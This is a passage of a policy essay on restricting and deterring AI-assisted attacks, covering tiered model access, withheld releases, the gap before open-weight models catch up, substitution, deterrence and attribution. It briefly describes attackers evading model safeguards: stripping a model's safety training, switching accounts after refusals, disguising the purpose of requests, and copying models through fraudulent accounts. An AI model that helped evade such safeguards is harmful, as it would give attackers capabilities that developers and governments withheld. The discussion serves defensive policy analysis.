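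A filter that checks only the request can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from a terrorist who asks the same question, so it either impedes useful work or helps the terrorist. Customer checks let a company give verified users a less restricted model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organizations to register before using the models best at exploiting security flaws. OpenAI also announced in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 that it planned a special access program for vetted life science researchers.

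Tiered access, like pathogen licensing, can't stop an insider such as the scientist the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters. Attackers can also steal a verified user's account. And vetting favors people a university or large company can vouch for, so an independent security researcher in Lagos may find it harder to qualify than a careless one at a bank. These are good reasons to monitor how verified customers use their access, but not to abandon the checks. A company without tiers would have to offer everyone the same model, which would probably be too restricted for defenders and still too helpful for attackers.

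Giving defenders early access withholds a model from attackers for a limited time. In April 2026 Anthropic chose not to generally release Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Its *Project Glasswing* gave the model first to defenders, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find flaws in their own software. In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations to the original 50 or so, subject to conditions (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The program withheld the model from attackers, but also from every hospital, school and small software company that wasn't on the list. Some of those organizations still benefit because they use software that the participants fix.

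All of these controls on hosted models depend on the last measure, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model privately without the controls. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, lists 38 ways to steal a model's files and defines five levels of security. It judges that the highest level, meant to withstand the most capable states, would need advances that no company could make quickly by itself. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminals and other non-state thieves, and said the most sophisticated attackers were out of scope. A state that stole a model would probably keep it to itself, so the theft might not help terrorists unless the state shared the model or someone stole it again.

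A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, by collecting many of its answers and training another model on them. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers did this to American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. If so, customer checks also protect a model's abilities from competitors who would publish them.

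### Metal detectors and kidnappings

Attackers who are denied one means usually have others. The classic evidence comes from airports. American airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in January 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. The economist William Landes estimated in 1978 that without the screening and the better odds of catching hijackers, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings of American planes by the end of 1976 than the 11 that occurred.

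*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examined whether terrorists switched to other kinds of attack after metal detectors made hijacking harder. It used quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988, divided by type. Enders and Sandler used vector autoregression, which predicts each quarter's count of one type of attack from recent counts of all the types. They added a variable that switches on when a policy begins, to test whether the counts departed from the earlier pattern. The paper reports that metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks involving diplomats, but increased kidnappings, assassinations and incidents in which terrorists seized a building and held people inside. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes the result as one-for-one substitution into other attacks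 that are hard to organize.

Later work supports this. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates research on crime policy, reports that in pooled studies, stronger airport security was associated with about 6.8 additional attacks of other kinds per time period. When the researchers counted hijackings and other attacks together, they found no significant effect.

Metal detectors may have reduced harm even if substitution left the number of attacks unchanged. These studies count attacks, so a kidnapped businessman counts as much as an airliner with 150 people on board. But substitution could have increased harm, since most hijackings of that period ended without any passenger being killed, while a successful assassination kills someone. The result also concerns transnational terrorism, whereas many of the people who hijacked American planes in those years were individuals who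 wanted to reach Cuba or collect a ransom. Few of them are likely to have gone on to storm an embassy. Organized groups with a lasting political aim have more reason to look for another method and are better able to find one.

In *Breaching the Fortress Wall* (RAND, 2007), Jackson, Chalk and colleagues studied how Palestinian organizations, Jemaah Islamiyah in Southeast Asia, the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka and the Provisional IRA responded when governments deployed new defensive technologies. They found that the groups changed how they operated, changed or replaced their own technology, avoided the defenses, or attacked them directly. The IRA, for example, spent years adapting its radio-controlled bombs while the British army adapted the equipment meant to jam them.

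Attackers have the same options when an AI company refuses them. The cell in Yemen changed how it operated by hiding what its missile software was for. Others can work without AI or use someone else's account. But the easiest response is usually to replace the technology by switching to another model.

### How long a refusal lasts

Refusing an attacker helps only to the extent that the refused model would have been more useful to them than their next best option, which is often another company's hosted model. Bunn argued that the worst-guarded sites account for most of the risk of nuclear theft, and the least careful AI company similarly limits what the others can achieve by refusing. Even if every hosted model refused, attackers could use an open-weight one, so refusals work for only about as long as open-weight models take to catch up.

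Several groups have estimated this gap by finding the earliest hosted model that did as well as the best open-weight one. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single measure of general ability, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a similar index from another organization. Two other estimates cover only computer security. Barry wrote *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* for Epoch, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

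| Ability and date | Leading open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General, average for January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | several | 4 months |
| General, December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 93 days |
| General, American models only, December 2026 (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Short cyber tasks, mid-2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | 4 months |
| Long simulated network attacks, mid-2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
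| Cyber, October 2026 (Barry) | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | 6 to 7 months |

The gap in cyber skills has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025. The gap in general ability has stayed at roughly three or four months. AISI's longer figure is probably more relevant to real intrusions, because it comes from a simulated attack with 32 consecutive steps. But AISI considers it weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. The simulated networks also had no active defenders.

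The figures could understate or overstate how long attackers wait. They count from a hosted model's public release, but Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the wait longer. The figures may also slightly underestimate the open-weight models, and so overstate the wait, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

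Mythos Preview is a direct test of how much time a company can gain by withholding a model. About five months after Anthropic announced it, the company's paper *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks without human help. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, and benefits if people think open-weight models are dangerous. But NIST, the US government's standards institute, also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. Z.ai had shown some caution by holding back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model.

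Five months is about the usual gap, so keeping Mythos Preview from the public doesn't seem to have slowed the competition much. Withholding it might have lengthened the gap if Chinese developers rely on copying the answers of American models, as is claimed, but they could have copied other models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that same month, and AISI counted both models' gains in cyber ability among the largest it had seen.

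A high price also partly denies a model to attackers, because fewer of them can afford to use it. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $1,000 Firefox attacks would cost about $77 each a year later. In the earlier ten-step example, an attacker with even odds at each step had a 9% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. If AI use were the whole cost of an attempt, the same budget would pay for 1,300 attempts a year later, and the chance would rise to 72%. Real attackers have other costs that don't fall as quickly, but AI is becoming a large part of the work in computer intrusions.

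Open-weight models are often cheaper than the hosted models they catch up with. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with either of two hosted Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. The biggest open-weight models still need expensive computers, which most people would have to rent. Someone who wants to run a model at home and leave no record with anyone has to wait longer. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best available performance within a year.

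### The House report on Chinese models

All the leading open-weight models in the table except Amazon's are Chinese, and this has drawn Congress's attention. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of the two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of the Chinese models. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that companies adopt these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize.

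IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customized versions of Qwen for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one of them would take six months. Both companies told investigators they had paid the developers nothing, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely such models are used.

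The House Homeland Security Committee is mainly worried about dependence on China, but two of its claims bear directly on misuse: that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, and that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. It also describes intrusions at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is consistent with substitution, but the reports don't show that the attacker had tried a hosted American model first, or would have failed without AI.

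Several of the report's 12 recommendations would do little about this problem. Barring Chinese models from federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure might protect American networks from hidden flaws in the models, but it would not restrict attackers like those who broke into Korean banks. The chairs also want the United States to build open-weight models of its own. That would serve the committees' trade aims by giving companies such as Airbnb an alternative, but it would conflict with their security aims by also giving attackers another option, unless the developers left out hazardous data or held back the most dangerous abilities.

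Few organizations can train a model close to the best, so the chokepoint is their decision to release the weights. Once a company has published them, a government can control only its own citizens' use. Washington has little say over that decision in China, but Beijing does, and the House report says it has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Its reasons would probably be commercial or strategic, but the effect on terrorists and criminals would be much the same. American policy also has a gap, because the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of new models reportedly doesn't cover open ones yet, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

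The case against restricting releases is that defenders use these models too. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and he argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both points have some merit. A company like Hugging Face, with its own engineers, gains a lot from a powerful model it can run privately. Hospitals gain mainly if someone else builds the model into a product that protects them, which takes time.

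Developers sometimes defend a release by saying that similar help is already available elsewhere. This can be true of each release, but if every developer reasons this way and goes slightly further than the last, attackers end up with much more help even though no single release changed much.

### What defenders can do with six months

In computer security, delaying an attacker's access to a capability by six months is useful because a flaw that has been fixed on every machine is no use to an attacker who arrives later. Critics of denial sometimes overlook this and treat the delay as worthless because the attacker gets the capability in the end. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reported that the participants had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks. It also reported that the work was now limited by how quickly people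 could verify flaws, tell the software's makers and fix them, rather than by how quickly they could find them.

Schneier, a security writer, was more critical in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complaining that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He was probably wrong about that, given the jump AISI measured, and few fixes would be normal so early in the program. But fixes are the right measure of success, because the head start did not help with any flaw still unfixed when GLM-5.3 appeared. To fix 10,000 flaws in five months, developers would have to fix about 65 a day, and users would then have to install the updates.

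Denial can also help if the attacker's substitute is worse. In the ten-step example, a model that raised the attacker's chance of success from 50% to 80% at three steps raised the chance of overall success from 0.1% to 0.4%. Suppose that model is hosted, and an attacker who is denied access has to use an open-weight model that raises the chance at those steps to only 70%. The chance of overall success is then about 0.27%, so a substitute that is only slightly worse at each of the three steps removes more than 40% of the increase. This benefit shrinks as open-weight models improve, and it disappears for any task they already do as well as the attacker needs.

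Substitutes can also be harder to use. Running a large open-weight model requires hardware or a rented server, and some skill to set it up. These obstacles are small for ShinyHunters or a state, but larger for a teenager who asked a chatbot about bombs because it was already on his phone. Hosted safeguards therefore probably do most to stop impulsive or unskilled attackers, just as metal detectors probably did more to stop individual hijackers who wanted a flight to Cuba than to stop organized groups.

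A delay of a few months helps less in biology, because defenses such as vaccines, better ventilation and DNA screening take years to put in place. The new American screening policy alone needs 11 months to take full effect, longer than any estimate in the table. Those estimates don't measure biological skills, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. But if the gap in biology is similar, defenders need to start preparing for a dangerous open-weight model before the hosted version appears.

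## Deterring attackers: punishment, attribution and attacks made to fail

Controls on materials and models still leave some people able to attack, so defenders also have to persuade as many of them as possible not to try. The United States relied on deterrence against the Soviet Union for four decades, but after 2001 many of its leaders thought it was useless against terrorists. President Bush told cadets at West Point in 2006 that terrorists "cannot be deterred – but they will be defeated," in a speech quoted at the start of Wilner (2008), in *Global Counterterrorism*.

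In a 2006 article, Trager and Zagorcheva identified three reasons for this pessimism. Terrorists seemed irrational, many of them were willing to die, and they lacked a "return address", meaning a territory or capital that a government could threaten. These reasons apply most strongly to a suicide bomber about to detonate, and much less to everyone who helped the bomber get there.

### Financiers, suppliers and bombers

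The Pentagon's research agency wanted to know what al-Qaida's members valued and how the United States could threaten it. *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism* (Davis and Jenkins, 2002), a study done for the agency, describes al-Qaida as a system of people with very different things to lose. Osama bin Laden might fear nothing, but some of the wealthy men who secretly funded him had families, businesses and reputations to protect. The system also included recruiters, suppliers, sympathetic clerics and heads of state. A government that can't frighten the leader can still deprive him of money or shelter by frightening the others.

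Davis and Jenkins preferred the word "influence" because they thought "deterrence" was too narrow. Wilner objects that deterrence always meant influencing people. More importantly, all these writers argue in some form that a threat must leave the target believing that holding back will spare it the punishment. The United States had vowed to destroy al-Qaida whatever it did next, so al-Qaida's leaders had little reason to show restraint.

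Trager and Zagorcheva tested the idea on two armed groups in the southern Philippines. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) wanted self-rule for the region's Muslims and had let foreign jihadists train in its camps. After September 11 the United States threatened to list the MILF as a terrorist organization, and later to withhold $30 million in aid for its area. Meanwhile, the Philippine government negotiated with the MILF over self-rule. In November 2002 the MILF promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaida and its Southeast Asian ally Jemaah Islamiah. It later gave the Philippine army intelligence on other militants.

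The two governments used force against the second group, Abu Sayyaf. About 1,300 American and more than 3,000 Philippine troops took part in an operation in the first half of 2002. The troops killed several hundred members, but most of the leaders survived, and the group moved to another island and resumed its bombings.

The comparison is suggestive, but the groups were too different for it to prove much. The MILF had political aims that Manila could partly meet, whereas Abu Sayyaf lived on ransoms. Later events mostly support Trager and Zagorcheva, since the MILF signed a peace agreement in 2014 and its leaders went on to govern an autonomous region. But in 2015 Philippine police found one of Jemaah Islamiah's most wanted bomb-makers living near MILF territory, and some MILF fighters joined the battle that followed, in which 44 police officers died. The threat seems to have changed the leaders'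 policy more reliably than their fighters' behavior.

The article's other main example is a 1996 agreement in which Hezbollah promised not to attack targets inside Israel and Israel promised to spare Lebanese civilians. The article judged that this had generally limited the conflict "to the present day". Within months of publication, in July 2006, Hezbollah seized two Israeli soldiers in a cross-border raid, and Israel went to war. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said afterwards that he had not seen even a 1% chance of such a war and would not have ordered the raid if he had known. Wilner takes this as evidence that Israel had failed to make its threat clear. Nasrallah's statement also suggests that he could be deterred.

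### The attacker's sum

These arguments all treat an attack as a choice that depends on its likely costs and benefits. In its simplest form, a person attacks if

P × V > C × F + E

where P is the chance of success, V is how much success is worth to the attacker, C is the chance of capture, F is how bad the punishment would be, and E is the effort of preparing. Different kinds of deterrence change different terms.

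| Term | What defenders do to it | What AI may do to it |
|---|---|---|
| P, chance of success | Lower it by protecting targets (deterrence by denial) | Raise it |
| V, value of success | Lower it by recovering quickly and refusing concessions | Little direct effect |
| C, chance of capture | Raise it through detection before an attack and attribution after it | Raise it if a company keeps records, lower it if nobody does |
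| F, punishment | Raise it through prison, sanctions or military force | No direct effect |
| E, effort | Raise it by denying materials and knowledge | Lower it |

Suppose success is worth 100 to an attacker, the chance of capture is 50%, the punishment is as bad as losing 30, and the effort of preparing is as bad as losing 4. (The units are arbitrary and the numbers are invented.) The right-hand side comes to 19, so the attacker goes ahead if the chance of success is above 19%.

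For someone who intends to die in the attack, F is roughly zero. The right-hand side falls to 4, and a 5% chance of success is enough. If nothing else entered the calculation, only nearly perfect defenses would deter a suicide attacker.

But such attackers still care about failing. Davis and Jenkins found in the historical record that terrorists willing to die disliked dying in futile attacks, and that their leaders worried about looking like losers. If the group loses 40 in wasted recruits and humiliation when an attack fails, the suicide attacker needs about a 31% chance of success, which is more than the ordinary attacker needed. An attacker who doesn't fear prison may therefore be easier to deter with good defenses.

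Wilner cites evidence that partly supports this. According to the former CIA director George Tenet, al-Qaida had prepared a cyanide attack on the New York subway in 2003, but its second in command, Ayman al-Zawahiri, called it off because it wasn't impressive enough to follow September 11 (V was too low, in the sum's terms). But Wilner also reports that nearly half the suicide bombings in one study of Afghanistan killed only the bomber, and the number of such attacks was still rising. The Taliban often sent poorly trained or mentally ill people, so its leaders lost very little when an attack failed. Fear of failure seems to deter groups when an attack takes a lot of resources or when their reputation depends on it.

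The sum also shows why smaller threats can work early in a plot. In the earlier ten-step example, a plotter with an even chance at each step has about a 0.1% chance of success at the start and a 50% chance when one step remains. Because the plot's expected value is about 500 times lower at the start than at the last step, a small risk of punishment may be enough to stop someone from joining. Trager and Zagorcheva recommend threatening people early, when even those who would die for a sure success may not bother. AI weakens this advantage. If it raises the starting chance to 0.4%, as in the same example, the threat has to be four times as large.

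Deterrence depends in every case on what the attacker believes. Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons had almost no chance of killing anyone, but the group's leaders didn't know that and kept spraying them. A chatbot that praises a plotter's bad plan could weaken deterrence even though it doesn't make the plotter more capable.

Deterrence by denial can also lead to substitution, as metal detectors did in the 1970s. Wilner asks whether airport security deterred al-Qaida, whose followers went from box cutters to a shoe bomb and then to liquid explosives. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that making attackers switch can be a partial success. Al-Qaida bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 partly because embassies in the Middle East were better protected. It would have preferred to attack those embassies, so protecting them reduced what it could gain, although the Nairobi bombing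 still killed more than 200 people.

### Seven years to name a suspect

Punishment deters only attackers who expect to be identified. In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and two senators. The letters infected 22 people, killing five, and closed a Senate office building for three months. Despite enormous effort, the FBI focused for several years on the wrong man, a former Army scientist, Steven Hatfill. The government eventually paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million.

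Meanwhile, scientists had noticed that a few of the bacteria in the letters formed unusual colonies, and traced this to four mutations. The FBI collected more than 1,000 samples of the same strain from laboratories and found all four mutations in only eight, all of which came from a single flask at the Army's biodefense laboratory. More than 100 people could have had access to that material, so investigators needed ordinary detective work to choose among them. They settled on the flask's keeper, Bruce Ivins, who had helped the FBI analyze the letters. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, and the FBI named him publicly that August.

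The case never went to trial. In 2011 a National Research Council committee reviewed the science and found that it didn't, by itself, establish where the anthrax came from. A would-be attacker could learn from the case that the FBI doesn't give up, but also that it took almost seven years to name a suspect. The FBI also had the advantage that very few people could get that strain, and laboratories had records of who they were. It might lack that advantage next time, because a novice who built a pathogen with help from an AI model would not be in any such records.

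### Reading a laboratory's habits from DNA

Genetic engineers habitually use certain building blocks and certain ways of joining them, and these choices leave patterns in the finished DNA. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) compare spotting these patterns to recognizing handwriting. In a 2020 competition, a machine-learning system correctly identified the laboratory of origin for 81.9% of the engineered DNA samples it was given.

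This is impressive for a list of more than a thousand laboratories, but nearly one answer in five was wrong, which makes it a poor basis for a trial or an airstrike. The samples were plasmids, small rings of DNA that researchers engineer routinely and share through public collections. Such a system can only identify laboratories whose work is in its training data, and that data largely omits the ones that handle the most dangerous pathogens. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues estimate that covering them would take 10 to 100 times as much data. Even after identifying the laboratory, investigators would still have to find the person responsible, as the anthrax case showed.

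AI complicates the method further. Nobody yet knows whether AI tools can hide an engineer's habits. If many people let the same model design their DNA, the patterns in it may well point to the model instead of any one user. Investigators would then need the developer's records to narrow the search, which exist only if the developer hosted the model.

Officials want much more from attribution than these methods can yet deliver. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) wants AI-enabled attribution to "eliminate the shield of anonymity" for both states and private attackers. But Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe the tools for recognizing engineered organisms as early research, and find no national system for combining genetic, medical, police and intelligence data. They argue that the government should build one before an attack and publicize it, since a secret capability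 can't deter anyone. They are right about publicity, but it helps only if the capability exists, and attackers can learn from the same report how much is missing.

### Making a biological attack fail

With attribution this uncertain, most recent writing on biological weapons puts more weight on making attacks fail. Parthemore and Weber (2021), in *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons*, argue that the tools built or tested during the COVID-19 pandemic could make a mass attack so ineffective that nobody would bother. Both are former Pentagon officials. (Deterrence by denial is different from denial of means, because the attacker here may well have the weapon but expects it to do little damage.)

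Under Parthemore and Weber's plan, laboratories would constantly sequence samples from patients and wastewater to catch an unfamiliar pathogen early. Companies would then quickly produce tests, drugs and vaccines, using methods they can adapt from one disease to another. South Korea had a COVID-19 test within two weeks, and one American vaccine candidate was ready for trials in just over a month. Parthemore and Weber also want allies to rehearse the response where enemies can see it. The United States and South Korea held such exercises between 2011 and 2015, partly to make North Korea doubt that a biological attack would be worth launching.

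The pandemic is a difficult example for this argument. Testing and approving a vaccine took about another eleven months, and more than 650,000 Americans had died by the time Parthemore and Weber wrote. They blame political failures more than technology, which is fair, but an attacker will judge a country by how it coped. Their case is stronger for anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person. Antibiotics given quickly can save most of the people exposed, so stockpiles and rehearsed distribution could make a catastrophic attack much less deadly.

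BioWatch shows how hard it can be to build the capability behind such a claim. The US government started it in 2003 to detect biological attacks with air samplers in more than 30 cities. Staff collect the filters by hand and take them to laboratories, so a result can arrive up to 36 hours after the release. By the end of 2014 the system had reported 149 detections, none of which was an attack. The Department of Homeland Security gave up on an automated replacement that year. A year later, Congress's auditors found that the department couldn't reliably say what size of attack the existing system would detect. According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, the system also hasn't kept up with the range of pathogens and methods an attacker might now use.

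BioWatch may have deterred someone anyway, since a plotter who believes a detector works reacts the same way whether or not it does. But a democracy can't keep up that bluff for long, because its auditors publish their findings, as they should, and attackers can read them.

The National Defense University, which trains senior American officers, returned to the subject in *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* (2026), from its Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction. DiEuliis, who co-wrote the framework, followed it with *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* (DiEuliis and Giordano, 2026), which argues that denial alone is too reactive because even the best detectors can miss a new agent, and drugs take time to make and distribute. The paper proposes adding "disruption", such as intercepting equipment or sabotaging a weapons program's computers, and "diminishment", such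 as using sanctions and visa rules to wear down a country's ability to build weapons.

Disruption and diminishment mostly make attacks harder and less likely to succeed, much as export controls and DNA screening do. They are better suited to stopping governments and large organizations, whose programs need buildings, staff and suppliers that intelligence agencies can find. Neither seems likely to do much to stop one person with a rented workspace. DiEuliis and Giordano acknowledge that pressure could drive weapons work further into hiding or slow useful research.

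### Recovery as a deterrent

Davis and Jenkins pointed out in 2002 that a country can also deter attackers by recovering quickly. Much of what a terrorist gains comes from the victim's reaction. A handful of anthrax letters disrupted much of the federal government, and the September 11 attacks stopped the American airline system for days. Davis and Jenkins warned that a country that tries to protect everything lets incompetent plotters impose huge costs just by making a threat. They thought such a country could learn from Britain, where IRA bombs in London had caused only modest disruption.

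Sherwood-Randall and colleagues turn this idea into a strategy for biological threats. They argue that threats of retaliation are weak when attribution may be slow or disputed, and that prevention will not stop every attacker. They would combine prevention with early detection, attribution, quick production of medicines and robust supply chains, so that an attacker expects little lasting damage. This lowers V as well as P in the sum.

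How well resilience deters an attack depends on what the attacker wants. A government that hopes to weaken the United States during a war gains less if the country recovers in weeks. An attacker who wants publicity or revenge may be satisfied with a hundred deaths, even if hospitals cope well afterwards. An apocalyptic group like Aum Shinrikyo might see a resilient society as a reason to make a bigger weapon.

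The best argument for resilience is that vaccine factories and disease monitoring save lives even if they fail to deter an attack, while a threat of punishment that fails to deter saves nobody. They also work equally well against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that COVID-19 cost the world about $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024, so even a small reduction in the damage from the next pandemic would pay for a lot of preparation.

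Recent American policy has done the opposite. In 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health, including $8.9 billion tied to the grants that pay for much of the country's outbreak detection and laboratory testing. A court ordered the government to restore the money for 23 states and the District of Columbia while their lawsuit continues, but other states have lost staff and equipment. The United States has also left the World Health Organization, which makes it harder to get early samples and data from abroad.

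### Naming hackers

Investigators usually identify hackers much faster than the FBI found a suspect for the anthrax letters. When hackers wrecked Sony Pictures' computers in November 2014, the FBI blamed North Korea in less than four weeks. Hackers leave evidence when they reuse tools, rent servers, make mistakes and sometimes talk on lines that intelligence agencies monitor. Reaching certainty still takes time. The NotPetya attack of June 2017 spread from Ukraine around the world and did an estimated $10 billion in damage. Western governments blamed Russia's military intelligence eight months later, and American prosecutors charged six of its officers in October 2020.

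Most of the people named in such indictments will never be tried, and critics call the charges symbolic. The best counterexample is China. The United States charged five Chinese military officers with stealing trade secrets in 2014 and threatened sanctions in 2015. That September, President Xi Jinping agreed that neither country would support hacking to steal commercial secrets. The security company FireEye then reported a steep decline in Chinese intrusions, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, before the agreement, and within a few years American officials were complaining of renewed theft. As with the MILF, a specific demand backed by a credible threat seems to have worked for a while.

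In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2016), the political scientist Joseph Nye argued that people who dismiss deterrence online are thinking too much about nuclear weapons. A nuclear deterrent has to work every time, but governments can accept an online deterrent that only reduces the number of intrusions, as they do with ordinary crime. Besides punishment and denial, he listed two other means of deterrence, norms (attackers may fear for their reputation) and entanglement (an attack would also hurt the attacker). China, for example, would damage its own economy by crippling America's.

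Davis and Jenkins had proposed a version of entanglement for disease. They suggested encouraging Middle Eastern journalists and officials to discuss how smallpox released in America would spread to their region and kill far more people in countries with weaker hospitals. The warning is true, and it might sway a group's supporters even if it didn't sway the group itself. But it doesn't apply to anthrax, and it relies on the attackers caring about someone who could catch the disease.

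In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a group of legislators, officials and outside experts set up by Congress, combined most of these ideas as "layered cyber deterrence". It wanted the United States to promote norms with its allies, deny attackers any benefit by securing important systems, and punish those who attacked anyway. It also called for plans to restart the economy after a major attack, an early official version of deterrence by resilience.

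The commission built on "defend forward", a policy the Pentagon had adopted in 2018 of disrupting hostile hackers on their own networks before they reached American ones. US Cyber Command reportedly cut off the internet access of a Russian propaganda company during the 2018 midterm elections. In 2020 it reportedly interfered with Trickbot, a network of hijacked computers that criminals used to spread ransomware, but the operators had it partly running again within weeks. Operations like these clearly make attacks harder to carry out, but it is less clear that they change anyone's decision to attack.

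In the months after the commission reported, Russian spies got into the networks of several American government departments through tampered software from the company SolarWinds, and nobody discovered them until that December. Deterrence has done little against espionage. But no state has used a cyberattack to cause mass casualties in the United States. This may be because states fear retaliation or because they never wanted to do it, and we can't tell which from the record. Wilner makes the same complaint about deterrence in general, that it is hard to prove why something didn't happen.

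Criminals are easier to study because police sometimes catch them. Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian who took part in a 2021 ransomware attack on as many as 1,500 businesses, was arrested when he crossed into Poland that October, and an American court later sentenced him to more than 13 years in prison. In 2024, American and British authorities named Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, as the leader of the LockBit ransomware gang and offered up to $10 million for help in catching him. Russia doesn't extradite its citizens. For a criminal in such a country, the chance of capture depends more on where he travels than on how good the investigators are.

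### Whom punishment can reach when attackers use AI

AI changes the attacker's calculation even if punishments stay the same. The ordinary attacker in the earlier example had a 20% chance of success, and a punishment of 32 was just enough to deter them. If AI doubles the chance of success to 40% and halves the effort, the punishment needed to deter them rises to 76. Governments can't raise punishments much for crimes that already carry life in prison, so they would have to raise the chance of capture or lower the chance of success.

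States remain the easiest attackers to threaten. A Russian or Chinese intelligence service that uses AI agents still belongs to a government with an economy and a territory, so the same sanctions and indictments apply, with the same mixed results. Deterring states from arming terrorists is harder with AI than with nuclear weapons. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, President Bush warned that it would be held "fully accountable" for any transfer of nuclear weapons or material, and investigators might have been able to trace such material to its source. A government that gave a militia a copy of a public AI model would leave no comparable evidence, and the militia would hardly need the government's help because it could download the model itself.

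Companies and suppliers are the closest equivalent to al-Qaida's financiers, because they have money and reputations to lose. They include firms that resell access to hosted models without checking anyone, sellers of stolen accounts, server companies that ignore complaints, and DNA suppliers that don't screen. Most are careless rather than malicious, so fines and liability suit them better than the threats Davis and Jenkins had in mind. The point about pairing threats with offers applies here too. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose giving some legal protection to AI developers who accept independent audits and thorough testing. Without such an offer, a developer might find it safer not to look for misuse, since its findings could be used against it in court.

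Punishment can also deter criminals who want to enjoy their money, at least where police can reach them. Research on ordinary crime has mostly found that a higher chance of capture deters people more than a longer sentence, so identifying attackers quickly probably matters more than adding new penalties for using AI. Against gangs in countries that protect them, defenders have to rely on making attacks unprofitable, by keeping working backups and paying fewer ransoms.

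Punishment has the least effect on people who expect to die, who act on impulse, or who are sure nobody will find them. The teenager who stabbed fellow pupils in Finland after using ChatGPT for his manifesto probably did not weigh the prison sentence he might face. For attackers like these, the useful threats are failure and early discovery. Punishment can partly deter a group such as Boko Haram. Its fighters already live with the risk of death, but its commanders hold territory and depend on suppliers, and governments can threaten both.

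Safeguards on hosted models can deter misuse as well as block it, but how well they deter depends on how they fail. Davis and Jenkins distinguish a defense that fails at random from one with an "open door", a gap that attackers can find and rely on. Suppose one filter stops 95% of dangerous requests but always lets through a particular trick, while a monitoring system catches only 30% of misuse, unpredictably. The filter looks better on average, but once the trick is public, the filter won't deter anyone who knows it. The monitoring can still deter, because an attacker who needs ten sessions with the model has a 97% chance of being caught at least once, if the sessions are independent.

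### What model logs add to attribution

When an attacker uses a hosted model, the company hosting it may have a record of what they asked, when, from which network address and with whose payment card. This record is often better evidence than investigators get from malicious software, because it can show what the attacker was trying to do. Anthropic's account of the Yemeni missile cell, for instance, describes a failed test and the engineers' attempts to explain it, which investigators would normally need a spy or an informer to learn.

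However, logs identify an account, but not always the person using it. Attackers use stolen accounts, false names and resellers, and Boko Haram's specialists switched accounts when a model refused their requests. Companies also have to keep logs long enough. Building a biological weapon could take a year or more, so a company that deleted its logs after a month would have nothing left when the investigation began. DNA suppliers that follow the new American policy must keep their records for at least eight years. A similar rule for AI conversations would cover far more people and much more private material, so keeping only the conversations that a safety system has flagged would make more sense.

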